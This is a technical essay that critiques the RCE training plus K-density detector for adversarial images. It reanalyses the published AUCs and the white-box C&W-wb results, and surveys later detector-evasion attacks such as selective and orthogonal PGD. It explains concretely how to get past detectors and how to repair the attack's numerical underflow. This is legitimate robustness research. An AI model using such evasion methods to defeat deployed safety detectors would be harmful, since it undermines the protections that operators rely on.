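Confidence detects plain C&W, which stops just past the decision boundary, almost perfectly. It fails against C&W-hc, where an AUC of 0.0% means that the classifier is more confident on practically every adversarial image than on every normal one. A defender could catch these images by rejecting unusually high confidence, but the attacker can choose κ. Some value between 0 and 10 should make the classifier about as confident on adversarial images as on normal ones, and neither a low nor a high confidence threshold would then separate them.

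RCE's effect on the network is clearest with non-ME. Against the plain C&W attack, non-ME has an AUC of 50.2% on the CE network, no better than guessing, because the wrong-class probabilities of normal images are as uneven as those of adversarial ones. On the RCE network its AUC is 94.7%, which fits the geometry behind the method.

The signal weakens when the attack continues past the boundary into the target class's region. Under C&W-hc, the AUC of non-ME on the RCE network falls to 53.6% on CIFAR-10, although it stays at 93.4% on MNIST. The theorems concern non-ME, and on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, aiming the attack at higher confidence is enough to remove nearly all of non-ME's value as a detection score.

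K-density performs better. Pang and colleagues write that K-density with RCE training performs best "in almost all cases", which is true if the comparison is with K-density on the CE network. Across the two datasets and six attacks, RCE training gives the higher AUC in ten cases, the same AUC in one and a lower AUC in one. But when all combinations of loss and score are compared, K-density with RCE training is best or tied for best in only six of the twelve cases. Confidence on the RCE network gives a higher AUC in five, including JSMA and plain C&W on CIFAR-10.

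K-density's lowest AUC is a better argument for it than its number of wins, because a defender doesn't choose the attack. On the RCE network, its AUC never falls below 91.8%, while non-ME falls to 53.6% and confidence to 0.1%. RCE also improves K-density considerably, raising its lowest AUC from 75.4% on the CE network to 91.8%.

FGSM on CIFAR-10 is the exception, where the figure falls from 99.7% to 98.0%. This means the share of pairs in which the adversarial image scores above the normal one rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.3% to 2.0%. Some of this increase may arise because FGSM fools the RCE network less often, so the two figures come from different sets of images.

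The K-density comparison also changes more than the loss, because it uses a different bandwidth for each network. Some adjustment is reasonable, since the two losses can produce hidden vectors on different scales, but the AUC depends on the bandwidth as well as the features.

In another experiment, RCE made it easier for the detector to tell random noise from an attack. This matters because cameras often produce noisy images, and a detector that rejects them would be of little use. Pang and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 0.04 on the 0–1 scale to CIFAR-10 images, which both networks still classified with low error. On the CE network, the noisy images had quite different K-densities from clean ones, and the detector could not tell them from JSMA or C&W-hc images. On the RCE network, their K-densities stayed close to those of clean images. The noise has a distortion of about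 5.9, over three times the average for C&W-hc on the RCE network, so the detector there responds to more than the size of the change.

These tests are good evidence that RCE changes the features a network learns and that standard attacks produce images with low K-density. They are much weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't produce images with high K-density. C&W-hc stops once the target class leads by 10. It never computes K-density, so nothing in the attack steers it towards the dense region of the target class, even if an image in that region lies close by. The AUC of 91.8% therefore applies only to the images where the attack happened to stop. A NeurIPS reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper even suggested that they could cut the oblivious tests altogether.

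### From AUC to false alarms

Even against an oblivious attacker, an AUC of 91.8% is compatible with catching anything from none to about 93% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A rough estimate requires an assumption about the scores. If those of normal and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, the K-density results on CIFAR-10 would translate as follows:

| Attack | AUC, CE | AUC, RCE | Caught at 1% false positives, CE | Caught at 1% false positives, RCE |
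|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.0% | 94% | 72% |
| C&W | 95.3% | 98.2% | 52% | 74% |
| C&W-hc | 75.4% | 91.8% | 9% | 36% |

The real scores may not follow bell curves, so these are illustrations, not estimates of the detector's performance. They still suggest that the small loss under FGSM might matter as much in practice as the gain under plain C&W.

Another detector shows a similar gap between AUC and usefulness. The detector in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares a network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. On MNIST, it had an AUC of 99.5% and caught 99.3% of adversarial images while rejecting 1.7% of normal ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 87.1%, and catching 95.3% of adversarial images meant rejecting 20.3% of normal ones, which few applications could tolerate.

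False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) uses the AUC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but acknowledges that it is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other. If 100 of 100,000 images were adversarial, a detector with the illustrative rates for C&W-hc on the RCE network would catch 36 attacks and reject 999 normal images, or about 28 false alarms for every attack caught.

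Pang and colleagues computed the AUC without the normal images that the network misclassifies, around 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Many of these probably lie between the classes, where K-density is low, so the detector would reject them more often than the normal images that were counted. Rejecting them is useful, because the network would have got them wrong, but leaving them out means that the AUC does not describe the images a deployed system would receive.

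Later papers often report the missing rates. *PASA* (2024), for example, sets its detector's threshold using only normal images and gives the share of attacks caught at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, alongside the AUC. With such rates, readers can also compare detectors with classifiers that resist attacks without a detector. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) makes this comparison for 14 detectors, chosen partly because their published results included either a robust error rate or specific pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates, rather than only an AUC.

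### What "white-box" meant in the first draft

The first draft of the RCE paper, from June 2017, made a narrower case for the defence, testing it with FGSM and using a different detection score, the J-score. It used the term "white-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier, which is an "oblivious" attacker in the published version's terms.

For the version published at NeurIPS in 2018, Pang and colleagues made K-density their main score, added stronger attacks and adopted Carlini and Wagner's three kinds of attacker. "White-box" now meant that the attacker knows the detector too. Anyone who cites the draft's white-box result is therefore citing evidence about the weaker attacker, who ignores the detector. Only the published version contains an attack aimed at K-density.

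## The authors' white-box test and what its numbers show

For their white-box test of RCE, Pang and colleagues used the attack on K-density that Carlini and Wagner had built for their 2017 survey of ten detectors.

### The 2017 attack on K-density

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed no special attack. They compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could find with the ordinary C&W attack, and the adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time. They concluded that K-density cannot work on CIFAR-10.

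That finding seems inconsistent with the AUC of 95.3% that Pang and colleagues report for K-density on a CE network under the same attack. The two groups trained different networks, and K-density depends heavily on the features and the bandwidth. Neither paper explains the gap, but K-density clearly works much better on the baseline in the RCE experiments than it did in 2017.

On MNIST, the detector did catch ordinary C&W images, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to the quantity that the attack minimises:

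‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), where ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KD(x′) − η, 0)

Here ℓ is the usual C&W term, which compares the target's logit with the others. The new term ℓ₂ penalizes low density. The constant η is the median of −log KD over the training images, so the penalty reaches zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of them. For example, if the median density is 0.5, an image with a density of 0.0005 starts with a penalty of 6.9, and its density must increase a thousandfold to remove the penalty.

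The attack has two phases. The attacker first solves the ordinary C&W problem, which produces an image that the classifier mislabels but the detector usually rejects. Starting from that image, the attacker then runs gradient descent on the full formula until the penalty is gone. Separating the phases lets the attacker choose a different c for each. To save time, Carlini and Wagner at first estimated the density from 100 random training images instead of all of them.

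The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, but the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81. At 3.81, they write, people begin to notice that something is wrong with the image. The attack also succeeded, with the same distortion, when the defender's detector used 95% of the training images and the attacker built a separate one from the remaining 5%.

Carlini and Wagner think K-density does better on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier work had shown that a very similar classifier resists attack on that dataset. They also caution against judging defences on MNIST alone, since its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results for RCE therefore deserve more weight.

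### The same attack on RCE networks

Pang and colleagues named their version C&W-wb. They kept the penalty, the median and the two phases, set κ to 0, and allowed the same search effort as for plain C&W. The attack took about 12 minutes per image on the CE networks and 22 on the RCE networks, averaged over the two datasets. These are the results for ResNet-32:

| | MNIST, CE | MNIST, RCE | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, RCE |
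|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks left below the density threshold | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Average distortion | 17.12 | 31.59 | 1.26 | 3.89 |

On the CE networks, nearly every attack passes the detector, as in 2017. On the RCE networks, more attacks stay below the threshold, and the average change is 1.8 times as large on MNIST and 3.1 times as large on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues print a few of the images and describe the changes as invisible on the CE network and as "macroscopic noises" on the RCE network. They conclude that the RCE images are not strictly adversarial, because a person can tell them from normal ones. They attribute the difference to RCE gathering normal images near low-dimensional surfaces in hidden space, which leaves the attacker a narrower region to hit.

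The paper calls the first row of the table a "ratio", which has caused some confusion. The conference slides by Pang and colleagues define it as the share of adversarial examples with a detection metric above a threshold. If the metric is K-density, this would be the share that passes the detector, and RCE would look far worse than CE. Only the definition in the paper and the poster fits the authors' argument. They define the ratio as the share of adversarial examples whose penalty is still above zero, which means their density is below the median.

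### Attackers without the parameters

For the black-box test, Pang and colleagues ran C&W-wb on ResNet-32 and fed the resulting images to ResNet-56. Fewer than 50% of the images fooled the second network on MNIST, and fewer than 15% did on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, K-density had an AUC above 95% for every pairing of losses. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs were lower:

| Network under attack | Images made on a CE network | Images made on an RCE network |
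|---|---|---|
| CE | 75.0% | 90.8% |
| RCE | 89.1% | 84.9% |

An attacker who knows the training method would copy it, so the fair comparison is between 75.0% for CE and 84.9% for RCE. RCE still has the advantage, though it is smaller than with the 89.1% figure.

The authors stress that the attack transfers badly even though the two networks are very similar. The choice of κ probably explains much of this. With κ = 0, the target class is barely ahead on the attacker's own network, and a slightly different decision boundary is enough to undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner used higher confidence when they wanted images to transfer. This raised their success rate against one of the other detectors on MNIST from 84% to 98% and increased the distortion by 28%. The black-box figures for RCE therefore come from an attack that skipped the most obvious step for improving transfer.

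### What a median threshold can establish

On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.12 of the attacks fell below the threshold, so 88% passed the detector. The threshold was unusually strict. Because it was set at the median of the training images, it rejects half of them, and probably more than half of new images, since a network usually fits its training images more closely. This makes the detector unusable in practice. A detector that rejects 5% of normal images has a much lower threshold, so every attack that passes the median threshold also passes the lower one.

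Carlini and Wagner had good reason to choose the median, since they wanted to show that an attack works, and an attack that evades a detector with a strict threshold also evades one with any looser threshold. But the median favours the defence as a measure of how many attacks a detector stops. Any detector with a threshold below the median catches at most 12% of these CIFAR-10 attacks, and possibly far fewer.

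Pang and colleagues give no AUC for the white-box attack, but the published share of adversarial images above the median density, 88%, sets an upper limit on it. If the normal images come from the training set, a random one has at most a one-half chance of having a higher density than an adversarial image above the median. For the other 12% of adversarial images, the chance is at most 1. The AUC therefore cannot exceed 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 1 = 56%.

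| K-density on CIFAR-10 | CE | RCE |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, plain C&W | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| AUC, C&W-hc | 75.4% | 91.8% |
| AUC, C&W-wb | at most 50% | at most 56% |

This calculation uses only the authors' own figures. K-density on the RCE network is at best slightly better than guessing on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who accounts for the detector. The 98.2% from the oblivious test has almost no bearing on that case.

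The same calculation gives a much higher upper limit for MNIST, about 88%, but the real figure could be well below that, depending on how far under the median the 77% fell. The penalty vanishes at the threshold, so nothing in the attack pushes an image beyond it, and an image that stops slightly short counts as a failure even though a usable detector would accept it. A plot of the densities would show how far short the images fell. Without one, 77% is only the largest share that a usable detector could have caught.

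A lower threshold would also let an attacker stop earlier, with less distortion, whereas C&W-wb keeps changing the image until it reaches the median. The distortions of 31.59 and 3.89 therefore probably overstate how much distortion is needed to pass a detector that someone might deploy.

### How large the changes are

Dividing these distortions by 255 and multiplying by the square root of the number of pixel values (28 for MNIST, about 55.4 for CIFAR-10) converts them to L2 distances on the 0–1 scale, which can be compared with other work. For CIFAR-10, 3.89 becomes about 0.85.

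Changing every pixel value by the full L∞ limit of 8 produces a distortion of 8, or an L2 distance of 1.74. The average change under C&W-wb is less than half of that. The attack may still exceed the L∞ limit at a few pixels, and changes concentrated in a few places are easier to see, which could explain why the printed images look noisy. But the size of the change is no reason to think that an ordinary attacker couldn't fool the RCE network.

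The authors also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and wanted the detector to accept those images as normal. The noise had a distortion of about 5.9, roughly 50% more than C&W-wb's 3.89. It is hard to treat that noise as harmless camera noise and yet dismiss the attack as too conspicuous to count. And visible noise protects a system only if someone looks at the image and knows what it should look like.

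Another weakness of the averages is that they appear to cover all the images the attack produced, including those the detector would reject. It would reject 77% of them on MNIST, so 31.59 is mostly the size of failed attempts, and the average for successful ones could be higher or lower.

The increase over the CE network is still evidence in RCE's favour. On CIFAR-10, nearly nine in ten attacks succeeded, but those needed about three times the distortion, a larger improvement than most of the detectors in the 2017 survey achieved. A better attack might need less.

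### Loss and detector together

A NeurIPS reviewer of Pang and colleagues' paper asked how much of the difficulty comes from the RCE loss and how much from K-density. The authors' results for plain C&W and C&W-wb give a partial answer, because together they cover all four combinations. The L2 distances are in brackets:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CE, no detector | 8.63 (0.95) | 0.65 (0.14) |
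| RCE, no detector | 11.04 (1.21) | 0.77 (0.17) |
| CE with K-density | 17.12 (1.88) | 1.26 (0.27) |
| RCE with K-density | 31.59 (3.47) | 3.89 (0.85) |

On CIFAR-10, RCE alone multiplies the distortion by 1.2 and K-density alone by 1.9. Together they multiply it by 6.0, whereas independent effects would give about 2.3. On MNIST, the separate factors are 1.3 and 2.0, and the combined factor is 3.7, whereas independent effects would give 2.5.

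So the two parts do more together than either does alone, as the geometry behind the method predicts. RCE hardly moves the decision boundary, but it seems to put the dense region of the target class further away. Theorem 1 does not explain this, since it covers only attacks that keep the gaps between the other logits fixed, and C&W-wb can change them.

In the MNIST column, K-density doubles the distortion on the CE network, close to the factor of 1.9 that Carlini and Wagner found with their 2017 attack. The absolute distances are about half of theirs, perhaps because Carlini and Wagner attacked a different network and always aimed for a chosen wrong class. Pang and colleagues thus seem to have reproduced the attack reasonably well on the kind of network for which it was built. This does not show that the attack works equally well on a network with a different loss and bandwidth.

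### Signs that the search is failing

C&W-wb has no limit on distortion. It searches for small changes but can make large ones, even turning the original into a completely different picture. Athalye and colleagues list any failure of an attack without such a limit as a warning sign.

Successful images exist for this detector. A training image of the target class has the label the attacker wants and a penalty of zero if the network labels it correctly and its density lies above the median. An attacker could start from such an image and move it gradually towards the original, checking at each step that it still passes. The failure rate would then be 0%, even if the result looked nothing like the original. In that case the defence would have worked, but only the distortion would show it. The shares of 0.77 and 0.12 therefore count the images on which this particular search failed, not the images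 for which no evasion exists.

A second experiment makes the problem plainer. With κ = 0, the adversarial images pass K-density but have low confidence, so a defender could catch them by checking confidence as well. Pang and colleagues therefore tried a high-confidence version of C&W-wb with κ = 5. Every attack failed, on both datasets and with both losses:

| Share left below the density threshold | MNIST, CE | MNIST, RCE | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, RCE |
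|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 1% | 77% | 0% | 12% |
| κ = 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The authors report this under the heading "The Limitation of C&W-wb" and infer that the attack has difficulty fooling confidence and K-density at once. That describes the attack fairly, but the result is not evidence for the defence, because the CE networks, on which the detector stopped practically nothing when κ was 0, do exactly as well as the RCE networks.

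Such a jump is hard to explain geometrically. With ten classes, a lead of 5 corresponds to a confidence of at least 94%, which a well-trained network normally reaches on many of its training images. Confidence and K-density also depend only on the last hidden vector. An image whose hidden vector lies among those of a class's training images should tend to get a confidence similar to theirs, so pursuing one goal should mostly help with the other.

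The oblivious tests are consistent with this, since K-density on the CE network has a lower AUC under C&W-hc than under plain C&W, both on MNIST (91.1% against 99.4%) and on CIFAR-10. Images made with κ = 10 thus tend to have higher densities than images made with κ = 0, even though the attack ignores density. A search with κ = 5 should begin its second phase closer to the threshold, yet it never reaches it. Most likely, the search breaks down when it has to satisfy both conditions, a problem that later attacks handle by treating the two goals separately.

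Pang and colleagues also write that iterative gradient attacks such as BIM could not fool any of the K-density detectors, even with an extra loss term for the detector. These include the detectors on CE networks, which C&W-wb defeats almost every time. The authors conclude that fooling a detector takes more precision than fooling a classifier. An equally good explanation is that their iterative attacks were too weak to measure the difference between the two training losses.

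They also say that the simpler attacks do badly on RCE networks, even without a detector, because the gradients are "less accurate as the first-order approximations", so following the gradient misleads the attacker more than it does on a CE network. This is close to the definition of gradient masking. The masking in the classifier is partial, since plain C&W still fools it every time. But C&W-wb also has to follow the gradient of K-density through the same network.

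Athalye and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when black-box attacks beat white-box ones, since an attacker with more information should never do worse. That sign is absent on CIFAR-10, where 88% of the white-box attacks pass the detector, while fewer than 15% of the transferred images even fool the classifier. But Athalye and colleagues add that their signs may not cover every case of masking, so this comparison does not rule out masking in the white-box test.

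### A possible numerical cause

The kernel offers one candidate for what went wrong on the RCE networks. A training image at distance d contributes exp(−d²/σ²) to the density, and σ² is ten times smaller for RCE networks than for CE networks. At a squared distance of 40, the two kernels give very different values:

| | Exponent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| CE, σ² ≈ 3.85 | −10.4 | 0.00003 |
| RCE, σ² ≈ 0.385 | −104 | about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

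Neural network training usually uses 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive value in that format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a contribution of 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ underflows to zero. If every training image is at least that far away, the computed density is exactly zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the gradient of the penalty is zero divided by zero. Adding a tiny constant inside the logarithm avoids this error but makes the gradient zero. In both cases, the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. On a CE network, the density would underflow only at a squared distance of about 400.

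The second phase would be especially vulnerable because it begins at an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary and is possibly far from all the training images of the target class. Athalye and colleagues list numerical instability as one cause of useless gradients and note that a defence can introduce it by accident.

The attacker can easily avoid underflow by factoring out the largest term in the density before taking the logarithm. With two training images at squared distances of 40 and 41, the exponents are −104 and −106.6, and the logarithm of the sum is −104 + log(1 + e^−2.6), or about −103.93. None of these numbers is too small for the 32-bit format, and the gradient points mainly towards the nearer image. An attacker could also start with a larger σ² and reduce it during the search.

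It is unknown whether underflow affected the published results. Pang, Du and colleagues (2018) run the attacks in TensorFlow 1.9, which uses 32-bit numbers by default, according to *Reverse Cross Entropy Training*, the guide to their released code. They then select the bandwidth and compute the AUC in Matlab, which uses 64-bit numbers by default and can represent e^−104. A density could therefore round to zero during the attack but not during the evaluation. The guide does not describe how the attack computes the kernel, so this remains a hypothesis.

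There are also reasons to doubt the underflow explanation. The authors may have chosen a smaller σ² because RCE places hidden vectors closer together, in which case squared distances of 40 may never occur. On CIFAR-10, most attacks on the RCE network succeeded, so their gradients must have been usable. Something other than underflow probably caused the failures with κ = 5 on the CE networks, where σ² is ten times larger.

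Even without underflow, the small σ² could hamper the search. At the same distance, −log KD is ten times as large and ten times as steep on the RCE network, yet a single constant c sets its weight relative to the logit term. Carlini and Wagner had this kind of problem when they attacked the detector that randomly switches off parts of the network. Their first attack left 60% of the adversarial images detectable because no single value of c suited the whole search, and it worked only after they rewrote the loss. They warn that an obvious choice of loss often makes a defence appear much more robust than it is.

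Anyone with a trained RCE network could test these ideas by counting how often the density is exactly zero when the second phase begins, then repeating the attack with the stable formula and separate constants for the two terms. If the share below the threshold on MNIST fell from 77% to almost nothing at a similar distortion, the published figure would reflect how the attack searched. If the share stayed high, or the distortion rose sharply, the case for RCE would be stronger.

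### The reviews

All three NeurIPS reviewers were broadly favourable. The first thought that the authors "appear to perform a proper evaluation", accepted that the adversarial images on the RCE network were visibly different, and noted that the authors do not claim to solve the problem completely. The same reviewer asked what the ratios of 1 and 0 meant, and the authors later made this clearer by printing them as fractions on the poster. The third reviewer listed the results against all three kinds of attacker as a strength and asked for a test on ImageNet, which the authors had left for future work.

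None of the reviews mentions that 88% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 passed, that the threshold would reject half of the training images, or that the attack failed on every network with κ = 5.

The second reviewer leaned towards acceptance but was the most sceptical about detection in general. This reviewer called the detector's AUC poor, suspected that the detector would reject many normal images, and pointed out that detectors are often easier to attack than classifiers. An attacker may want the detector to reject every image rather than the classifier to mislabel one. In a semi-autonomous car, this would make the system keep handing control back to the driver. The reviewer asked for experiments on this kind of attack.

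The oblivious tests already give some evidence that an attacker can make the detector reject an image, because every adversarial image it catches is an example. On the RCE network, plain C&W images have a lower density than normal ones in 98.2% of pairs on CIFAR-10, and their average distortion from the originals is only 0.77. An invisible change is therefore often enough to trigger "NOT SURE", and an attacker who wanted only rejection, and didn't also have to change the label, might need an even smaller one.

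## Later attacks on detectors, and a proof of how hard detection is

Nobody appears to have published a new white-box attack on RCE since the RCE paper's own C&W-wb test in 2018, so there is no measurement of how RCE fares against a stronger one. The later evidence comes from attacks on other detectors and from a theorem about detectors in general, and it applies to RCE only by inference.

### Where a second test might have appeared

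*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gathers published defences for AI agents to break. Its list of 46 papers includes two later defences from Pang's group, but not RCE. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) breaks four detectors, none of them RCE. Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* examines the claims of 14 detectors, and RCE is not among them either.

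*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* comes closer because it involved training new RCE networks, including a ResNeXt-50 for CIFAR-100, but training these networks does not in itself involve attacking K-density on them.

Some paper's appendix may still contain an unnoticed white-box result for RCE, but the terminology makes it hard to search for. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), uses "white box" for an attacker who knows the classifier and "perfect knowledge" for one who also knows the detector. A table of white-box results for detectors may therefore contain only oblivious attacks.

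We can infer little about RCE's strength from the lack of a second test. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics rarely count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so researchers tend to attack eight to thirteen in one paper and look for a shared weakness. Old code also makes testing harder. Most of the defences tried for the benchmark would not run after a few hours of work, often because of outdated libraries, and RCE's code needs TensorFlow 1.9.

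*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) ran another white-box test of K-density without RCE. It attacked several detectors on CIFAR-10, including a baseline called "Artifacts", named after the paper in which Feinman and colleagues introduced K-density. Even with thresholds that rejected 10% or 20% of normal images, this baseline caught almost none of the attacks in the worst case. This result agrees with that of C&W-wb, which got past K-density on the CE networks nearly every time, but it doesn't show how much the RCE loss adds.

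### Why a summed loss goes wrong

An attacker who knows about the detector has two goals, the wrong label and a passing score. The usual approach adds the two losses together, with a constant λ to balance them:

classifier loss + λ × detector loss

Bryniarski and colleagues call the typical failure "perturbation waste". The search uses too much of its permitted change on exceeding one condition and fails to meet the other. For example, the detector might rate an image as extremely normal while the classifier still labels it correctly.

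Attacks on a plain classifier had largely avoided this balancing problem. In PGD, clipping enforces the limit on the change, which leaves only one loss to optimise. With a detector, clipping still enforces the limit, but the attack must also meet two conditions that depend on neural networks, so it needs the balancing constant λ again. The right λ is unknown in advance, and a value that suits the end of a search may be wrong at its start.

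A made-up image with two pixel values, p and q, shows how badly this can go. Both values start at 0, and the attacker may change each by at most 1 in either direction. The image gets the target label when the label score, p − 0.5, is at least 0. The detector accepts the image when the detector score, 2q − 2p − 0.5, is at least 0. Raising p therefore raises the label score but lowers the detector score.

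An adversarial example exists: at p = 0.6 and q = 1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3. But gradient steps on the label score plus λ times the detector score don't lead there for any positive λ:

| λ | Where the search ends (p, q) | Label score | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Exactly 0.5 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Above 0.5 | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | 3.5 |

With a small λ, the search goes further than it needs to in changing the label, and with a large λ, it goes further than it needs to in evading the detector. At exactly 0.5, the two effects on p cancel, so p never moves. An evaluator who tried a hundred values of λ would report that the detector had stopped every attack.

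### Selective and orthogonal steps

The selective method of Bryniarski and colleagues uses one loss at each step instead of the sum of both. Before each step, the attacker checks whether the image has the target label. If it doesn't, the step follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. If it does, the step follows the gradient of the detector's loss. No step goes towards a goal that the image has already met, and neither loss drowns out the other, even if one gradient is far larger.

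In the example, with steps of 0.1, the attacker first takes five steps to raise p to 0.5, which produces the desired label. The next step follows the detector's gradient, which raises q by 0.1 but also lowers p by 0.1. This loses the label, so the attacker needs another step to restore it. The search alternates between these two kinds of step until it reaches (0.5, 0.8), where both conditions hold, after 21 steps in total.

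The orthogonal method avoids the zigzag by removing from each step the part that would disturb the other goal. If u is the gradient the attacker wants to follow and v is the gradient of the other goal, the step goes along

u − (u·v / v·v) v

which is at right angles to v. (The update rule printed in the paper, read with the usual notation for projections, would only rescale u. The text beside it describes the version given here.)

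In the example, the label score has gradient (1, 0) and the detector score has gradient (−2, 2). The corrected label step goes along (0.5, 0.5), so p and q rise together and the detector score stays the same. The corrected detector step goes along (0, 2), which raises q without changing the label. Five label steps lead to (0.5, 0.5) and three detector steps then lead to (0.5, 0.8), so the search takes 8 steps instead of 21.

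The correction is only as accurate as the linear approximation at that point. Real networks are nonlinear, so a step at right angles to the other goal's gradient still disturbs that goal a little.

### Four broken detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors that had appeared at leading conferences and that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training. Gradient attacks drift towards these patterns and produce recognisable activations.
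- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to spot adversarial images from the classifier's inner activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which receives a transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks at statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

They attacked the last on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. For each image they picked a wrong class at random and counted the attack as a success only if the image got that label and also passed the detector. These are the success rates of the orthogonal method, with L∞ limits on the 0–1 scale, where 0.031 is the usual 8/255:

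| Detector | Earlier success rate | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 37% | 100% | 72% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual limit and a false-positive rate of 5%, the protected classifiers classified 0% of the attacked images correctly, and the detectors caught 0% of them. At the smaller limit, DLA still stopped most of the orthogonal attacks. The selective method did much better against DLA, with a success rate of 83%, but slightly worse against SID. Neither method was stronger against both detectors, so an evaluator should run both.

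The honeypot experiments also show that a detector can do well in an oblivious test and still fail against another attack. FGSM cut the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector distinguished FGSM images from normal ones with an AUC of 99.4%. The same detector caught none of the orthogonal attacks.

Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the steganalysis detector, replacing its original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network to get usable gradients. They therefore showed that an attack can evade detection based on these pixel statistics, but they did not break the exact system that was published. For the honeypot defence and DLA, the original authors confirmed that the adversarial images evaded detection.

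### How far this carries over to K-density

The last column of the table allows a rough comparison with RCE, because the median threshold in C&W-wb corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 50%. At that rate, the orthogonal method succeeded in 62% to 98% of cases, while C&W-wb got 88% of its images past K-density on the RCE network for CIFAR-10. C&W-wb had an easier task because it had no limit on how much it could change an image, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 is already similar to those against broken detectors. It is still unclear how much distortion an attack on CIFAR-10 needs. On MNIST, only 23% of images got through, so there is more room for a better search to raise the success rate.

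K-density is a smooth function with a gradient, which is one property that suits the new attacks. It also uses the classifier's last hidden layer, but using inner layers did not save DLA from being defeated.

C&W-wb may already have some of this benefit, however, because its label and density terms each stop falling once the image meets that term's condition. This clipping prevents the worst overshooting and would be enough to solve the two-pixel example. But it doesn't balance the two terms against each other while neither condition is met, or against the distance term. The version with κ = 5 failed on every network, including those trained with CE, so bad balance is a plausible cause, and separate steps would be an obvious thing to try.

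An attacker would have to adapt the orthogonal method to use it against K-density. The detector measures density among training images of the predicted class, which is the original class until the label changes. A step designed to keep the detector's score unchanged would therefore hold the image close to the cluster it needs to leave. The attacker should instead compute the density for the target class from the start. Neither method can help if the density rounds to zero, unless the attacker first switches to the numerically stable formula. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against "blindly applying this attack" to defences it wasn't designed for.

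Attacks defeated all four detectors at the usual perturbation limit, so it would be surprising if RCE with K-density resisted a carefully adapted attack. But of the four, only the honeypot defence changes how the protected classifier is trained, as RCE does, and it does so for a different purpose. Nobody has measured how much of RCE's threefold increase in distortion on CIFAR-10 would remain under such an attack.

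### From a detector to a classifier

Waiting for someone to break each new detector is slow, but Tramèr found a way to judge a detector's claimed robustness before anyone attacks it. He proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of half that size.

A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the unchanged image and gives it the right label.
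- For every changed version within ε, it either gives the right label or rejects.

One can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. The classifier first runs the detector on the input and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

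To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε = 8 on a normal image x, and an attacker moves x by at most 4 to produce x′.

1. If the detector accepts x′, the label is right, because x′ lies within 8 of x.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches within 4 of x′. The search can't come back empty, because x itself is in that region and the detector accepts it.
3. Whatever accepted image the search finds lies at most 4 from x′, which lies at most 4 from x. It is therefore at most 8 from x, and an accepted image that close must have the right label.

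The classifier is right in every case, even without being given x. Averaging over all images gives the theorem that the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's at ε, and its accuracy on normal images is at least the detector's. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L2 and L∞. Tramèr compares it to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

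Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because it has to search a region with thousands of dimensions for an image the detector accepts. That search is generally intractable when the detector is a neural network.

Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn unlimited computing time into robustness. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones, which suggests that robustness is limited by data. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses its extra computation only after training. His argument rests on experience, and he says the question is open. A very slow classifier far better than today's best could exist, but anyone who claims to have a detector that implies such a classifier should say so and expect close scrutiny.

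Conversely, a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input if the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it. Its accuracy on normal images can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy. Robust detection at ε is therefore about as hard as robust classification at ε/2.

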